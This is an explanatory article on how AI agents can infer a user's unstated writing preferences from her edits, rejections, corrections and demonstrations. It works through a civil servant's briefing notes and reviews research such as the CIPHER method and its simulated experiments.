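# Inferring a person's working rules from their edits and corrections of agent output

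## What does it mean to infer a person's working rules from their edits?

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as drafting an email, summarising a report or changing code. The person often revises the result before using it, and her revisions contain information about how she wants the work done, much of which she never put into her instructions. Inferring working rules from edits means turning that information into sentences that the agent can apply to later tasks. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) formalised the problem, and several recent lines of research build on it.

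Suppose that a policy analyst in a transport department has an agent draft her briefing notes. One morning it produces this:

> The pilot cut average journey times by 8 percent. Extending it to two more routes might cost £400,000. We recommend extending the pilot.

She changes it, and the minister receives this:

> We recommend extending the pilot. The pilot cut average journey times by 8 percent. Extending it to two more routes would cost £400,000.

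The recommendation has gone to the top and a hedge has disappeared. In the same week she passes on two other notes without touching a word. One is a background note on cycling that recommends nothing. The other covers flood forecasts, and "may" and "likely" turn up in nearly every line of it. From the edit to the pilot note, the agent might write down any of these rules:

1. Open every briefing note with the recommendation.
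2. Never hedge.
3. When a note asks the minister for a decision, put the recommendation first and state costs plainly, unless the figures are in dispute.

All of these rules fit the pilot note, as several rules nearly always fit a single edit. "Never hedge" fits the flood note poorly if her silence there meant approval. The long rule looks the most sensible but is the most speculative, since she didn't mention disputed figures in her edit.

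### The evidence and the rule

An *edit* is a change the person makes directly to the draft. When the analyst sends a note on unchanged, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "empty edit", which keeps unchanged notes in the record alongside the others. A *rejection* gives the agent less information, because the analyst discards the draft without supplying a replacement.

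She might also give the agent a *correction*, telling it in words that it did something wrong or should act differently, such as "don't bury the recommendation". *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections to coding agents, such as "clean temporary files before finishing". Finally, a *demonstration* is finished work of her own that shows how a task should be done, such as the notes she wrote last year before she had an agent. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations because an agent's draft limits and steers what a person makes of it, while someone who starts from a blank page is free of that influence.

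A *latent preference* is whatever drives the analyst's edits that she has not stated to the agent. She may not be fully aware of it herself. Gao and colleagues conjecture that hidden preferences drive edits and that ordinary language can describe them. This is plausible when she changes where a recommendation appears, but less so when she only corrects a wrong date, because the mistake explains that edit without any preference.

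A *rule* is a sentence stating what the agent should do. Much of the literature calls it a preference description. Zhou and colleagues extract four parts from each correction, and the long rule about the minister contains all of them. The behaviour is to put the recommendation first and state costs plainly. The scope, meaning the tasks, projects, readers or period to which the rule applies, is the analyst's briefing notes to the minister. The condition is that the note asks for a decision, and the exception is when the figures are in dispute. Without the scope, the agent will also start opening the analyst's emails to colleagues with recommendations, and without the exception it will present a contested estimate as settled.

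A description of an edit can be accurate but too vague to use as a rule. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, infer preferences from people's edits to article summaries. It correctly wrote that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries were no shorter. The description didn't include the original or final length, so the model had no target length. A usable rule would be something like "keep summaries under 80 words".

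### The rounds and their cost

Gao and colleagues describe the work as a series of rounds, numbered t = 1, 2, …, T. Each round runs as follows:

1. The person and her surroundings supply a context xₜ: her request, plus whatever else the agent can see, such as the text on her screen or her calendar.
2. The agent writes a draft yₜ.
3. She edits it into y′ₜ. If she changes nothing, y′ₜ = yₜ.
4. The agent incurs an edit cost cₜ = Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ), where Δ measures the amount of change between the two versions.

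The agent's goal is to minimize the sum of cₜ over all T rounds. There is no separate training period, so every note the analyst edits is both training data for the agent and a test of what it has learned so far.

For Δ, Gao and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. They count in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. With whole words as the unit, to keep the arithmetic simple, the analyst's hedge gives this count:

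"might possibly cost" → "would cost": replace one word, delete one word, cost 2.

Moving the recommendation takes five deletions at the bottom and five insertions at the top, which brings the distance for the whole edit to 12. The analyst made the move with one cut and paste, but the hedge may have required her to go back and check the estimate. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a block of text and doesn't account for thought. It measures how much the text changed, which researchers use as a stand-in for effort.

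The size of an edit is only a loose stand-in for a person's opinion of the text. Gröner and Chiou asked participants to rate how well each summary suited its intended readers, on a scale from 0 to 100, before revising it. Across the 30 people whose data they kept, the correlation between these ratings and the token edit distance was only −0.32. People tended to change a summary less when they thought it more suitable, but the relationship was too weak to infer their opinion from the size of the edit.

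Gao and colleagues' framework, PRELUDE, adds an inference step to each round, which their algorithm CIPHER carries out. Before drafting, the agent infers a preference fₜ from the history of earlier drafts and edits, then uses it to write yₜ. The person edits yₜ according to her latent preference, f*ₜ. The framework assumes that if the agent infers this preference exactly (fₜ = f*ₜ), her edits will be as small as possible.

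That minimum need not be zero, because the agent may handle a correct preference clumsily and a person may edit in ways that contradict her own preference. Gao and colleagues therefore compare every method with an oracle, an agent that receives the true preference at the start of each round. In their 2024 experiments, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the person who edited them. Over 200 article summaries, the oracle accumulated an average edit cost of 6,573, compared with 48,269 for an agent that learned nothing. Knowing the preference therefore removed most of the editing in that set-up, but not all of it.

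### Why researchers want the rules in words

An agent could learn from the same edits without stating a rule. It could store old drafts with their edits and include some in the prompt as examples, or its developers could adjust the model's weights through training. The first advantage of written rules is control. If the agent has written "never hedge", the analyst can open the list, see the mistake and add "except in forecasts". She can't correct a set of weights that way. She could delete a misleading stored example, but she would have to guess which one caused the mistake.

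The other argument for written rules is that retraining is expensive and risky. Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, becomes very expensive when each of millions of users needs a separate version. Training only a small add-on to the model costs less, but developers test a model for safety before they release it, and the results may no longer hold once its weights change. A written rule goes into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

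Some methods combine the two. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to extract rules from feedback and decide which ones to keep. After training, the model still records what it learns about a particular user as a list of sentences, and adding to the list requires no further training.

Written preferences also convey some things less well than examples do. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two, using GPT-4o both to infer the preferences and to play the user. Written preferences needed about a tenth of the tokens when the agent did a task, and they worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical. Examples worked better for format. When a user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, the method tended to infer several related but inexact preferences about hashtags, emojis and attention-grabbing phrasing. A single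 sample tweet conveys the format more directly. This suggests that a sentence can capture the analyst's "recommendation first" rule better than the exact layout of her department's template.

### How this differs from ranking answers

Gao and colleagues use "preference" to mean a description, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone". The word also has an older meaning in this field. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, developers show annotators different answers to the same request and ask which is better, so a preference is a ranking.

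Annotators are also paid to rank answers to other people's requests, whereas the analyst edits because she needs the note. Misra and colleagues infer from this that edits will be of reasonable quality. That is a fair starting assumption, though a person in a hurry also has reason to stop at "good enough". Users seldom rank answers in ordinary work because, as Gao and colleagues observe in the slides for their paper, an agent normally gives only one.

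An edit does contain a ranking, however. Misra and colleagues show that one edit supplies three signals that researchers usually study separately:

- a ranked pair, with the edited version above the draft;
- a finished text for a model to imitate;
- a cost, which a model can learn to reduce.

A person's edited version is more reliable as evidence that she prefers it to the draft than as an example to imitate. If an analyst fixed the opening and ran out of time for the rest, her version is still better than the draft, but a model that imitated the whole text would also copy the paragraphs she didn't get to.

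The pair also differs from the usual RLHF pair, in which the model typically generates both answers independently and they may differ in dozens of ways. The analyst's two versions differ only where she edited. This narrows the search for a rule to a moved sentence and two altered words, though it doesn't show why she made those changes.

### Faithfulness, overfitting and compliance

If the agent keeps a list of rules and the analyst is still rewriting the openings of her notes after a month, the amount of editing shows that something is wrong, but not what it is.

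*Faithfulness* is how closely an inferred rule matches what the person wants, as distinct from how much editing it saves. If every note that month dealt with settled costs, the rule "never hedge" would have cut her editing considerably, but she would still reject it on seeing it. A rule can also be true of someone and save her no editing, because the model would have behaved that way without it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found preferences of this sort, including "clear", in the set that Gao and colleagues had used for their experiments.

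To measure how closely the two quantities are related in those experiments, they also gave agents every subset of the true preferences, from none to all, and compared the accuracy of what each agent had been told with the edit distance that followed. The correlation was −0.43. It is weak partly because the accuracy score marks a description as correct if it resembles the right preference set more than any other, so a half-right description can score the same as a complete one. Even so, a fall in editing is weak evidence that the agent has understood the person.

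*Overfitting* is a different failure, in which a rule fits the edits it came from but fails on new tasks. Say the analyst once changed £400,000 to £430,000 because the contractor had sent a new quote. The rule "Give the cost as £430,000" explains that edit completely but is useless for the next note. Wang and colleagues build their method around this problem. Feedback often mixes lasting preferences with requirements specific to one request, and an agent that stores both will apply those one-off requirements to later work where they do harm. A sound rule can also be applied too widely. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems for personal agents with simulated users whose preferences differed between work and private life. Keeping notes in files helped the agents choose the right preference more often, but they also applied preferences outside the setting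 where the user held them.

*Compliance* is whether the agent follows a rule that it has. Putting the rule in the prompt does not ensure this. Zhou and colleagues ran six models on a test built from real corrections to coding agents. The models satisfied 55.0% of the checks when given the full list of rules, and 31.6% without any. Li and colleagues also treat acquiring a preference, selecting it at the right moment and acting on it as separate stages. They report that agents' default behavior was hard to override even when the correct preference was available.

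Each failure needs its own check. The analyst can read a rule and judge whether it is faithful. Testing the rule on notes that weren't used to produce it will expose overfitting. To check compliance, someone has to compare the draft with the rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. Mistaking one failure for another can make the rules worse. Suppose the agent has the correct rule, "recommendation first", but ignores it. The analyst moves the recommendation up again, and the agent takes her edit as evidence that the rule was wrong and rewrites it.

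## What do an edit, a rejection and a demonstration each leave uncertain?

The analyst moved one recommendation to the top of one note, and her agent has to work out how far the preference extends. Several rules fit the edit, so the agent can't tell from it alone. Researchers met this problem years earlier in *programming by example*, where a user gives a computer a few inputs with the outputs she wants, and the computer searches for a program that turns those inputs into those outputs.

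Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes an Excel help forum user who wanted to extract phone numbers from messy lines of text and posted a few examples. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", which worked on those examples but failed on a line without a bracket. The second took three characters before the first hyphen and eight after it, but failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third matched groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and the user was satisfied.

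Other programs might have satisfied her too. Gulwani points out that the expert could have required digits instead of any characters, or required every number to begin with 865, as all the numbers in the thread did. The user might never have found a line in her spreadsheet on which these programs gave different results. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) lists five ways to extract "706" from the single string "425-706-7709". One takes the second number, and another takes everything between the first hyphen and the last. To tell them apart, the user needs a *distinguishing input*, one on which their results differ. Given "425-706-7709-12", the first method would still return "706", but the other would return "706-7709".

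Gulwani's system ranks simpler and more general programs first and highlights the cells where the remaining candidates give different results, so that the user can check them. In Gulwani's tests, it never needed more than four rounds with the user, but it sometimes found the right answer for an odd reason. A colleague wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. The system's program didn't check for the word "pictures". It counted slashes, because the addresses of the picture pages all had six and the others didn't. It would have missed a page stored directly in the pictures folder, whose address would have had only five.

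Such a program was good enough for the spreadsheet user, because she could see all her data and any program that handled it correctly would do. But the analyst's agent has to draft notes on subjects that haven't come up yet. The rule "Put the recommendation first in notes that mention money" might fit every edit the analyst has made so far and still be wrong for a note on a new subject.

People often narrow the possibilities by asking why someone chose a particular example. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) models this reasoning. A "literal listener" gives equal probability to every program that fits the example, while a pragmatic listener picks the program an informative speaker would have chosen this example to convey. This works if the analyst is trying to teach, but she edited the pilot note because it was due that morning, so the agent can't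 infer anything from her choice of note.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| What the analyst does | What the agent can tell | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a draft | Where she changed it, and how | Why she did so, and where else she would do the same |
| Rejects a draft | She didn't want to use it | Which part was wrong, and what she wanted instead |
| Corrects the agent in words | What she objected to, and sometimes the scope | How widely to apply a correction that doesn't state its scope |
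| Supplies finished work | What a complete result looks like | Which of its features matter to her |

A rejection gives the agent less information than an edit or a demonstration. Suppose a note involves ten choices with two options each, such as whether to hedge and whether to open with the recommendation, which makes 1,024 possible combinations. If only one would satisfy the analyst, her rejection rules out a single combination and leaves 1,023. Even that assumes she rejected the note because of a fault in the draft, when she may have rejected it because the minister had cancelled the meeting. An edit that reverses two of the choices gives the agent far more information.

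A correction can be the most informative evidence, because the analyst can state its scope: "In notes to the minister, don't bury the recommendation." But people tend to be briefer. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, collected requests for changes from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the median request in the test set was 41 characters long. One user wrote "no bullet point". That is clear enough for the current list, but the agent can't tell whether the user would object to bullet points next time. Coding agents have the same difficulty deciding whether a correction applies to one task or to a whole project.

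A demonstration, by contrast, contains too much information. The notes the analyst wrote last year may all open with the recommendation, run to about 300 words and use the department's template. The agent can see these features but can't tell which she chose and which she only tolerated. More notes will help it identify the accidental features, which vary from note to note, but they won't show whether she chose the template, because every note uses it.

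Comparing a demonstration with the agent's own attempt doesn't necessarily isolate the important features either. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise an encyclopedia article on hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a single short sentence. The edit distance was 17 between the two haikus and 16 between the first haiku and the sentence, so by this measure the sentence was closer to the first haiku than the second haiku was, even though it ignored the preference for a haiku. Two texts written separately differ in most of their words even when they follow the same rule, unlike a draft and its edited version.

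### Silence as evidence

The analyst also gives the agent information when she leaves a draft unchanged, but the agent can easily infer too much from this. The calculation below applies Bayes' rule to invented numbers to show why.

Suppose the agent has three explanations for her edit to the pilot note. She may want the recommendation first in every note, she may want it first only in notes to the minister, or the edit may have been a one-off. The agent assigns them prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The edit fits all three equally well, so the probabilities don't change.

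The agent then drafts a note to a colleague with the recommendation last, and the analyst leaves it alone. The probability of this is 0.1 if she wants the recommendation first in every note, and 0.95 under the other two explanations. Later she edits a second note to the minister just as she edited the first. The probability of that is 0.9 if she has either rule, and 0.05 if the first edit was a one-off.

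For each explanation, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability of each event. It then divides each product by the sum of the three products, 0.3025, so that the results add up to 1.

| Explanation | Prior | Colleague's note left alone | Minister's note edited | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first in every note | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0270 | 0.09 |
| Recommendation first in notes to the minister | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2565 | 0.85 |
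| A one-off | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0190 | 0.06 |

The second edit nearly rules out the possibility that the first was a one-off, but both rules predicted it, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Only the colleague's note does, because the rules predict different responses to it. The agent's confidence in the narrower rule rests entirely on the analyst having said nothing about the note.

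Suppose she skims notes to colleagues and misses half of the breaches in them, but still checks the minister's notes carefully. The chance that she lets a breach in a colleague's note pass rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the posteriors become 0.33, 0.62 and 0.05. If she is equally lax with the minister's notes, her chance of catching a breach there falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the posteriors are 0.32, 0.60 and 0.08. If she sends notes to colleagues without reading them, her silence is equally likely under every explanation, so the two rules tie at 0.48 each.

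So the agent has to estimate how likely the analyst was to act if something had bothered her. If she fixed a typo in the last paragraph of the colleague's note and left the recommendation beneath it unchanged, she had evidently read that far, and her silence is stronger evidence that nothing bothered her. If she forwarded the note within seconds, her silence is very weak evidence.

Writers may also leave a text alone because it reads well. According to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors made substantially fewer edits to AI-generated abstracts, mainly because of properties of the text such as readability and less because of their prior beliefs about AI. The analyst could therefore make fewer edits to a fluent draft even if its structure is no closer to what she prefers.

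Another limit is that the calculation can compare only the explanations on the list. If both of the minister's notes asked for money and the colleague's didn't, "recommendation first in notes that ask for money" would have predicted the analyst's behaviour just as well. The agent would still give the minister rule 0.85, because nobody had proposed the alternative.

### Facts and preferences in the same edit

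Some edits reflect no preference, because the analyst is correcting a mistake or adding something the agent didn't know. Research on text revision separates an *edit action*, such as inserting or deleting words, from an *edit intention*, the writer's reason for doing so. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys this work and describes a common way of sorting intentions into surface edits, which fix grammar or formatting, and meaning-changing edits, which add information, correct facts or simplify.

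The same action can belong in more than one of these categories. When the analyst changed "might cost" to "would cost", she may have disliked the hedge, or she may have confirmed the price with the contractor. The edit looks the same either way. Wikipedia editors often attach a comment explaining a change, and several datasets that Lan and colleagues review include these comments, but the analyst has no reason to write one for her agent.

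Researchers usually assign a single intention to each edit, and Lan and colleagues list edits with several intentions as an open problem. They also warn that comparing large stretches of text can mix different goals. The agent should therefore treat the moved recommendation and the missing hedge in the pilot note as two edits, since the reasons for them may be unrelated.

One practical response is to filter out factual changes before learning from edits. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that drafts outreach emails, prompts a language model to check whether an edit concerns format or style. If it doesn't, as when the user changes a date, the model outputs that there is nothing to learn. Otherwise it summarises the change and the situation, for example that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first writing to Jack about available dates.

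This filter would stop an agent from turning a corrected figure into a rule. But it has to infer the user's intention from the text, so it could easily misclassify the analyst's "would". It would also discard lasting preferences about content. If she adds a contact's name to every note, the filter would discard each addition as a content edit, even though a rule could save her the trouble.

Kikuta's study gives some idea of how often people ask for changes that an agent could not have foreseen. It tests whether models can predict a user's next request for a change to something just produced, such as code, a document or an email. The data comes from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. Kikuta used 12,298 conversations, each from a different user, and held out the 1,136 most recent, from January to July 2025, for testing.

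Eight models read each test conversation up to where the user asked for the change, and each wrote five predictions. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had split the real request into separate requirements and judged a prediction correct only if it met all of them. A human annotator checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 93.

The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, had a correct prediction among its five for 10% of the requests. The strongest, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, reached 47%, or 28% counting only its first prediction. A fixed list of five popular requests, including "Make it shorter and more concise", matched 17%. gpt-6.1-sol predicted 66% of the requests with one requirement but only 13% of those with three or more.

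For our purposes, the largest gap is between requests that users could have made from the conversation alone, such as shortening a text or fixing an error, and requests that introduced new information. gpt-6.1-sol predicted 57% of the first kind and 18% of the second. In one case, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user wanted to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host it, but the conversation hadn't mentioned that meeting. Judging from the overall scores, about a quarter of the test requests introduced new information.

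If that user had typed the sentence into the email herself, an agent looking for preferences might have concluded that she likes emails to mention meetings. Other new information is less specific to one occasion. Kikuta's category also includes new goals and constraints, some of which could be lasting preferences that the user was stating for the first time. The models also had no record of each user's earlier edits, so the results don't show how much better they would have done with one.

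Kikuta also trained a model to hold back predictions that were likely to be wrong. At one setting this raised gpt-6.1-sol's success rate to 62%, but users would have seen suggestions after only 28% of the responses. Kikuta didn't test the suggestions on users, so we don't know whether they would save anyone effort.

### How the draft shapes the edit

An edit also depends on the draft it started from. A person may stop editing once the text is good enough, so what she leaves unchanged may be something she accepted from the agent but wouldn't have chosen herself.

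*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that wrongly believes a user likes a question-and-answer format. The agent summarises an article about hot dogs under four questions, including "What is a hot dog?" and "Where did hot dogs originate?". The user, played by a language model, wants a style suitable for young children. When asked to edit the summary, the simulated user simplifies the language and calls the hot dog "a yummy snack", but keeps all four questions. When asked to write a summary from scratch with the same preference, it writes two ordinary paragraphs.

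The agent's mistake has survived the edit and now looks like the user's choice. If the agent learns from the edited text, it will find support for the preference it wrongly inferred and use the format again, and the user will probably leave it in again. This is only one example, and a person might have deleted the questions straight away, but it shows how an agent could confirm its own errors, especially if it treats silence as approval.

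The theory in Misra and colleagues helps to show what the agent can still trust. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns draft y into y′ in context x, and π*(y | x) for the probability that an ideal agent would write y. They then assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

Suppose an ideal agent would be four times as likely to put the analyst's recommendation first as last. She is then four times as likely to move the recommendation up when a draft puts it last as to move it down when a draft puts it first. This can hold even if she edits very little, because the equation compares only the two directions, so her edits can still reveal which version she prefers.

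Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has some chance of producing the ideal text from any draft. A user who never removed the question headings would violate this assumption. The agent could still learn from her edits that she prefers simpler words, but it would never see the layout she would have chosen.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues conclude that the agent and the user should each write their own version, and they built their test environment that way. This takes almost no effort when the user is simulated. But the analyst has an agent so that she doesn't have to write every note herself, and asking her to do so would use up the time it is supposed to save. People who like working from drafts seem to care about saving time. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people who edited AI-written text to match their own style, participants who wanted to work that way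 again tended to rank efficiency higher, while those who put originality first were somewhat more likely to prefer writing alone.

Edit distance is also a less useful measure when people write from scratch. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replaced editing with independent writing in Gao and colleagues' set-up, the already weak correlation between preference accuracy and length-adjusted edit distance shrank from −0.43 to −0.11. They therefore preferred to have a language model judge how well each text followed each preference.

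For the analyst, the objection to edits is stronger for the agent's choices she left alone than for those she changed. The agent can treat the recommendation she moved as good evidence of the order she wants, and treat the layout she didn't touch as undecided. To learn her layout preferences, it could look at the notes she wrote before she had an agent, which would require no extra writing from her.

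## How does a language model turn edits into a written preference?

PRELUDE, a framework from Gao and colleagues, requires an agent to infer a preference from past edits before it writes each draft, but doesn't specify how. Their method, CIPHER, has a language model write a phrase explaining the edit when a person changes a draft heavily, then reuses that phrase for similar documents. CIPHER stores everything it learns about a person as a list of these phrases.

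### One round of CIPHER

Suppose the analyst and her agent have been through a dozen notes together, and she now wants one asking the minister to extend a bike-hire scheme. CIPHER would handle the request like this:

1. A small language model converts the context, meaning her request and the material that comes with it, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
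2. CIPHER compares this vector with the vectors of all earlier contexts and picks the k most similar. The measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
3. Each of those k contexts has a preference stored with it. The main language model merges them into one short phrase, fₜ, keeping what most of them have in common. In the first round there is nothing to merge, so fₜ is empty.
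4. The main model drafts the note, with a sentence in its prompt stating that the user prefers fₜ.
5. The analyst edits the draft, and CIPHER computes the edit cost cₜ.
6. If cₜ exceeds a tolerance δ, CIPHER gives the model the draft and the edited version and asks what they reveal about her preferences in style and formatting. The answer becomes the preference for this round. If cₜ is δ or less, CIPHER keeps fₜ.
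7. CIPHER stores the vector with the preference from step 6.

A round therefore needs at most three calls to the main model: one to merge, one to draft and one to explain the edit.

Here is what steps 2 and 3 might look like for the bike-hire note, with k = 3 and invented similarities:

| Earlier note | Similarity | Stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes, asking the minister for money | 0.91 | Recommendation first, plain costs |
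| Journey-time pilot, asking the minister for money | 0.88 | Recommendation first |
| Background note on cycling | 0.86 | Neutral and descriptive |
| Flood forecasts | 0.31 | Not retrieved |

Two of the three retrieved preferences put the recommendation first, so the merged phrase probably will too.

The stored phrases describe a behaviour but no scope, conditions or exceptions. In CIPHER, the retrieval step determines the scope by applying a preference to any document that resembles the one it came from. That works well if the analyst's preferences vary with the subject. But if she next asks for a note to a colleague about the same bike-hire scheme, the closest matches may well be the same three notes, and the colleague will then get a note that opens with a recommendation.

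CIPHER also never revises a stored preference. A wrong phrase stays in the list, and the agent can override it only at the merging step, when better phrases from similar documents outnumber it. If the analyst changed her mind about where recommendations belong, the agent would keep following her old preference until it had stored enough phrases that reflected the new one.

### Why a light edit keeps the old preference

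The tolerance in step 6 prevents the agent from losing a preference after following it correctly. Suppose CIPHER drafts the bike-hire note with "recommendation first" and the analyst changes nothing. If CIPHER then prompted the model to explain the difference between the two identical texts, the model would output that she had no particular preference, and CIPHER would store that output. CIPHER avoids this by keeping fₜ when the edits fall within the tolerance.

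The tolerance can make CIPHER miss small but important edits, though. Replacing "might possibly cost" with "would cost" has an edit cost of 2. If δ were 5, CIPHER would treat a note with only that change as a success and learn nothing about hedging, however often the analyst made the same correction.

Keeping fₜ also adds a copy of it to the list, which gives it more weight the next time CIPHER merges preferences for a similar note. If the analyst let the draft through because she was in a hurry, that extra weight may go to a wrong preference.

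### The simulated experiment

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER in 2024 on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. Each test ran for 200 rounds. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, explained the edits and merged the preferences. It also played the user.

The user's preference depended on where a document came from. For summaries there were five sources:

- news articles, which the user wanted as playful stories for young children, in short sentences;
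- Reddit posts, as brief, immersive narratives in the second person;
- Wikipedia pages, as brief bullet points with parallel structure;
- abstracts of scientific papers, as tweets in simple English with emojis;
- film reviews, as direct and concise questions and answers.

The emails were based on documents from four sources. For example, an email about a personal problem had to be informal and have no closing, while one based on a paper's summary needed a professional greeting and closing. The researchers drew equal numbers of documents from each source and shuffled them. They never told the agent which source a document came from, so it had to recognise a film review, for example, from the text alone.

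The simulated user worked in two stages. GPT-4 first answered yes or no to whether the draft suited someone who wanted the given style. If it answered no, the researchers prompted it again to revise the draft to fit the style. Otherwise, the draft stayed the same. The researchers added the first stage because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit directly, even if the draft already satisfied the preference.

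An unchanged draft was unusually informative because it meant that GPT-4, the simulated user, had compared the draft with the preference and approved it. It was therefore reasonable for CIPHER to keep the phrase it had used.

### How much editing CIPHER saved

The table gives edit costs and token use over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. The researchers tried two models for computing the vectors, MPNET and BERT. For CIPHER and for stored examples, the table uses whichever model gave the lower edit cost on each task, with five retrieved items in every case.

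| Agent | Summaries: edit cost | Summaries: tokens used | Emails: edit cost | Emails: tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 150,000 | 31,103 | 165,000 |
| Past edits as examples | 38,560 | 800,000 | 30,949 | 1,155,000 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 300,000 | 8,391 | 222,000 |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 167,000 | 1,851 | 162,000 |

For summaries, CIPHER reduced editing from about 241 tokens per document to 165, closing 37% of the gap between no learning and the oracle, which needed 33. For emails, it reduced editing from about 156 tokens per document to 42, closing 78% of the gap to the oracle's 9. The email result is less certain because the total varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 3,038 tokens. BERT's small advantage over MPNET, whose total was 10,058 tokens, could therefore easily be chance.

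The share of drafts that the simulated user accepted without edits rose slightly over the 200 rounds. This accounts for only part of the improvement, so CIPHER must also have reduced the size of the remaining edits.

Using past edits as examples took more than twice as many tokens as CIPHER for summaries and about five times as many for emails, because the prompt had to contain five old drafts and their edited versions in full. The examples saved almost no editing on emails, but this result may understate how well the method works. The email prompt that Gao and colleagues print for it labels the stored emails as summaries of an article, which could have led to worse drafts if the experiment used that wording.

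Another agent retrieved the same kind of examples but had to state the user's preference before writing each draft. It inferred the preference anew from five pairs of texts each time, whereas CIPHER inferred a preference from one pair after each edit and saved it. The agent's lowest edit costs were 40,747 for summaries and 24,292 for emails, well above CIPHER's.

CIPHER reduced editing of emails by 73%, which is puzzling because it was in effect retrieving past emails at random. The method depends on retrieving documents that call for the same preference as the current one. This mostly worked for summaries, where 76% of the retrieved documents came from the right source with MPNET and k = 5. For emails, the figure was between 25% and 27% for every version of CIPHER, and random selection would have given 25%.

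The email preferences may have been easy to satisfy. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran this test in 2025, they had a language model rate how well each text showed the user's true preferences, from −2 to 2. On emails, an agent that knew nothing about the user scored 0.86, compared with 1.57 for the oracle. On summaries, the two scored −0.74 and 1.62. So almost any sensible advice about emails could have helped a lot. That can't fully explain CIPHER's email result, because agents that learned one preference for all emails saved much less editing than CIPHER did. Still, the result is poor evidence that CIPHER can tell when each preference applies. The summaries are a better test of that.

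### How one preference developed

Gao and colleagues print three preferences for each source of summaries, sampled from early, middle and late rounds. For film reviews, the true preference was "question answering style, direct, concise". The agent's versions were:

- Round 12: "The user prefers a straightforward, clear, and concise writing style with factual formatting."
- Round 123: "The user prefers a clear and concise question and answer format with straightforward language."
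- Round 199: "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity"

With five sources in equal numbers, the agent would have seen only two or three film reviews by round 12. By then it had picked up "direct" and "concise" but had described the most visible feature of the edits, the questions, as "factual formatting". By round 123 it had the format right. By round 199 it had added "whimsical", which matches nothing in the true preference. The word also appears in the phrases for paper abstracts in rounds 111 and 193, so it may have spread from other documents through retrieval and merging.

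The phrases for Reddit posts show a different weakness. In round 194, the agent's written preference was "Poetic and descriptive language, narrative perspective shift to second person". The second half describes the user's edit to a draft. As an instruction for a new summary, it could mean that the text should start in the third person and switch partway through.

### Where the inference went wrong

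In a manual review of the MPNET version's summary failures, the most common problem was the step that explains an edit. The agent usually found part of the preference but missed the rest, especially for news articles and Reddit posts, where the user wanted several things at once. It often overlooked the second-person narrative and struggled with subtler qualities such as "immersive" and "inquisitive". For film reviews, it occasionally learned only "consistent format".

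The wording of CIPHER's prompt probably contributed. It restricts the model to "a short phrase" and to preferences that are "widely used", and both restrictions favour general descriptions over specific ones. The prompt also leaves out fₜ, the preference used to generate the draft. If the draft already had bullet points and the user only shortened it, the model has to infer that the bullet points matter too, even though they didn't change.

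The agent most often missed "brief" and "short sentences", although it could come up with "concise". The simulated user's edits may be part of the reason. In one printed example, GPT-4 had to make a 126-word summary of a Reddit post about a neighbour's cat brief, immersive and emotional. The paper prints only the first 115 words of the edited version, which do not yet reach the question of whether to feed the cat. An agent that saw this edit would have had little reason to conclude that the user liked brevity.

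Merging phrases also lost detail. When some retrieved phrases mentioned "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the merged phrase often kept only "narrative". The agent prompts for what most phrases share, which favors vague phrases because they overlap with nearly all the others. For the analyst, "recommendation first" and "clear structure" could merge into "clear structure", which omits where to put the recommendation.

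Retrieval failed mainly when a document's subject resembled the subject of documents from another source. For instance, a Wikipedia page about a film could bring up preferences for film reviews. One wrong match among the five did little harm, because the other four could outweigh it.

### Keeping more of what happened

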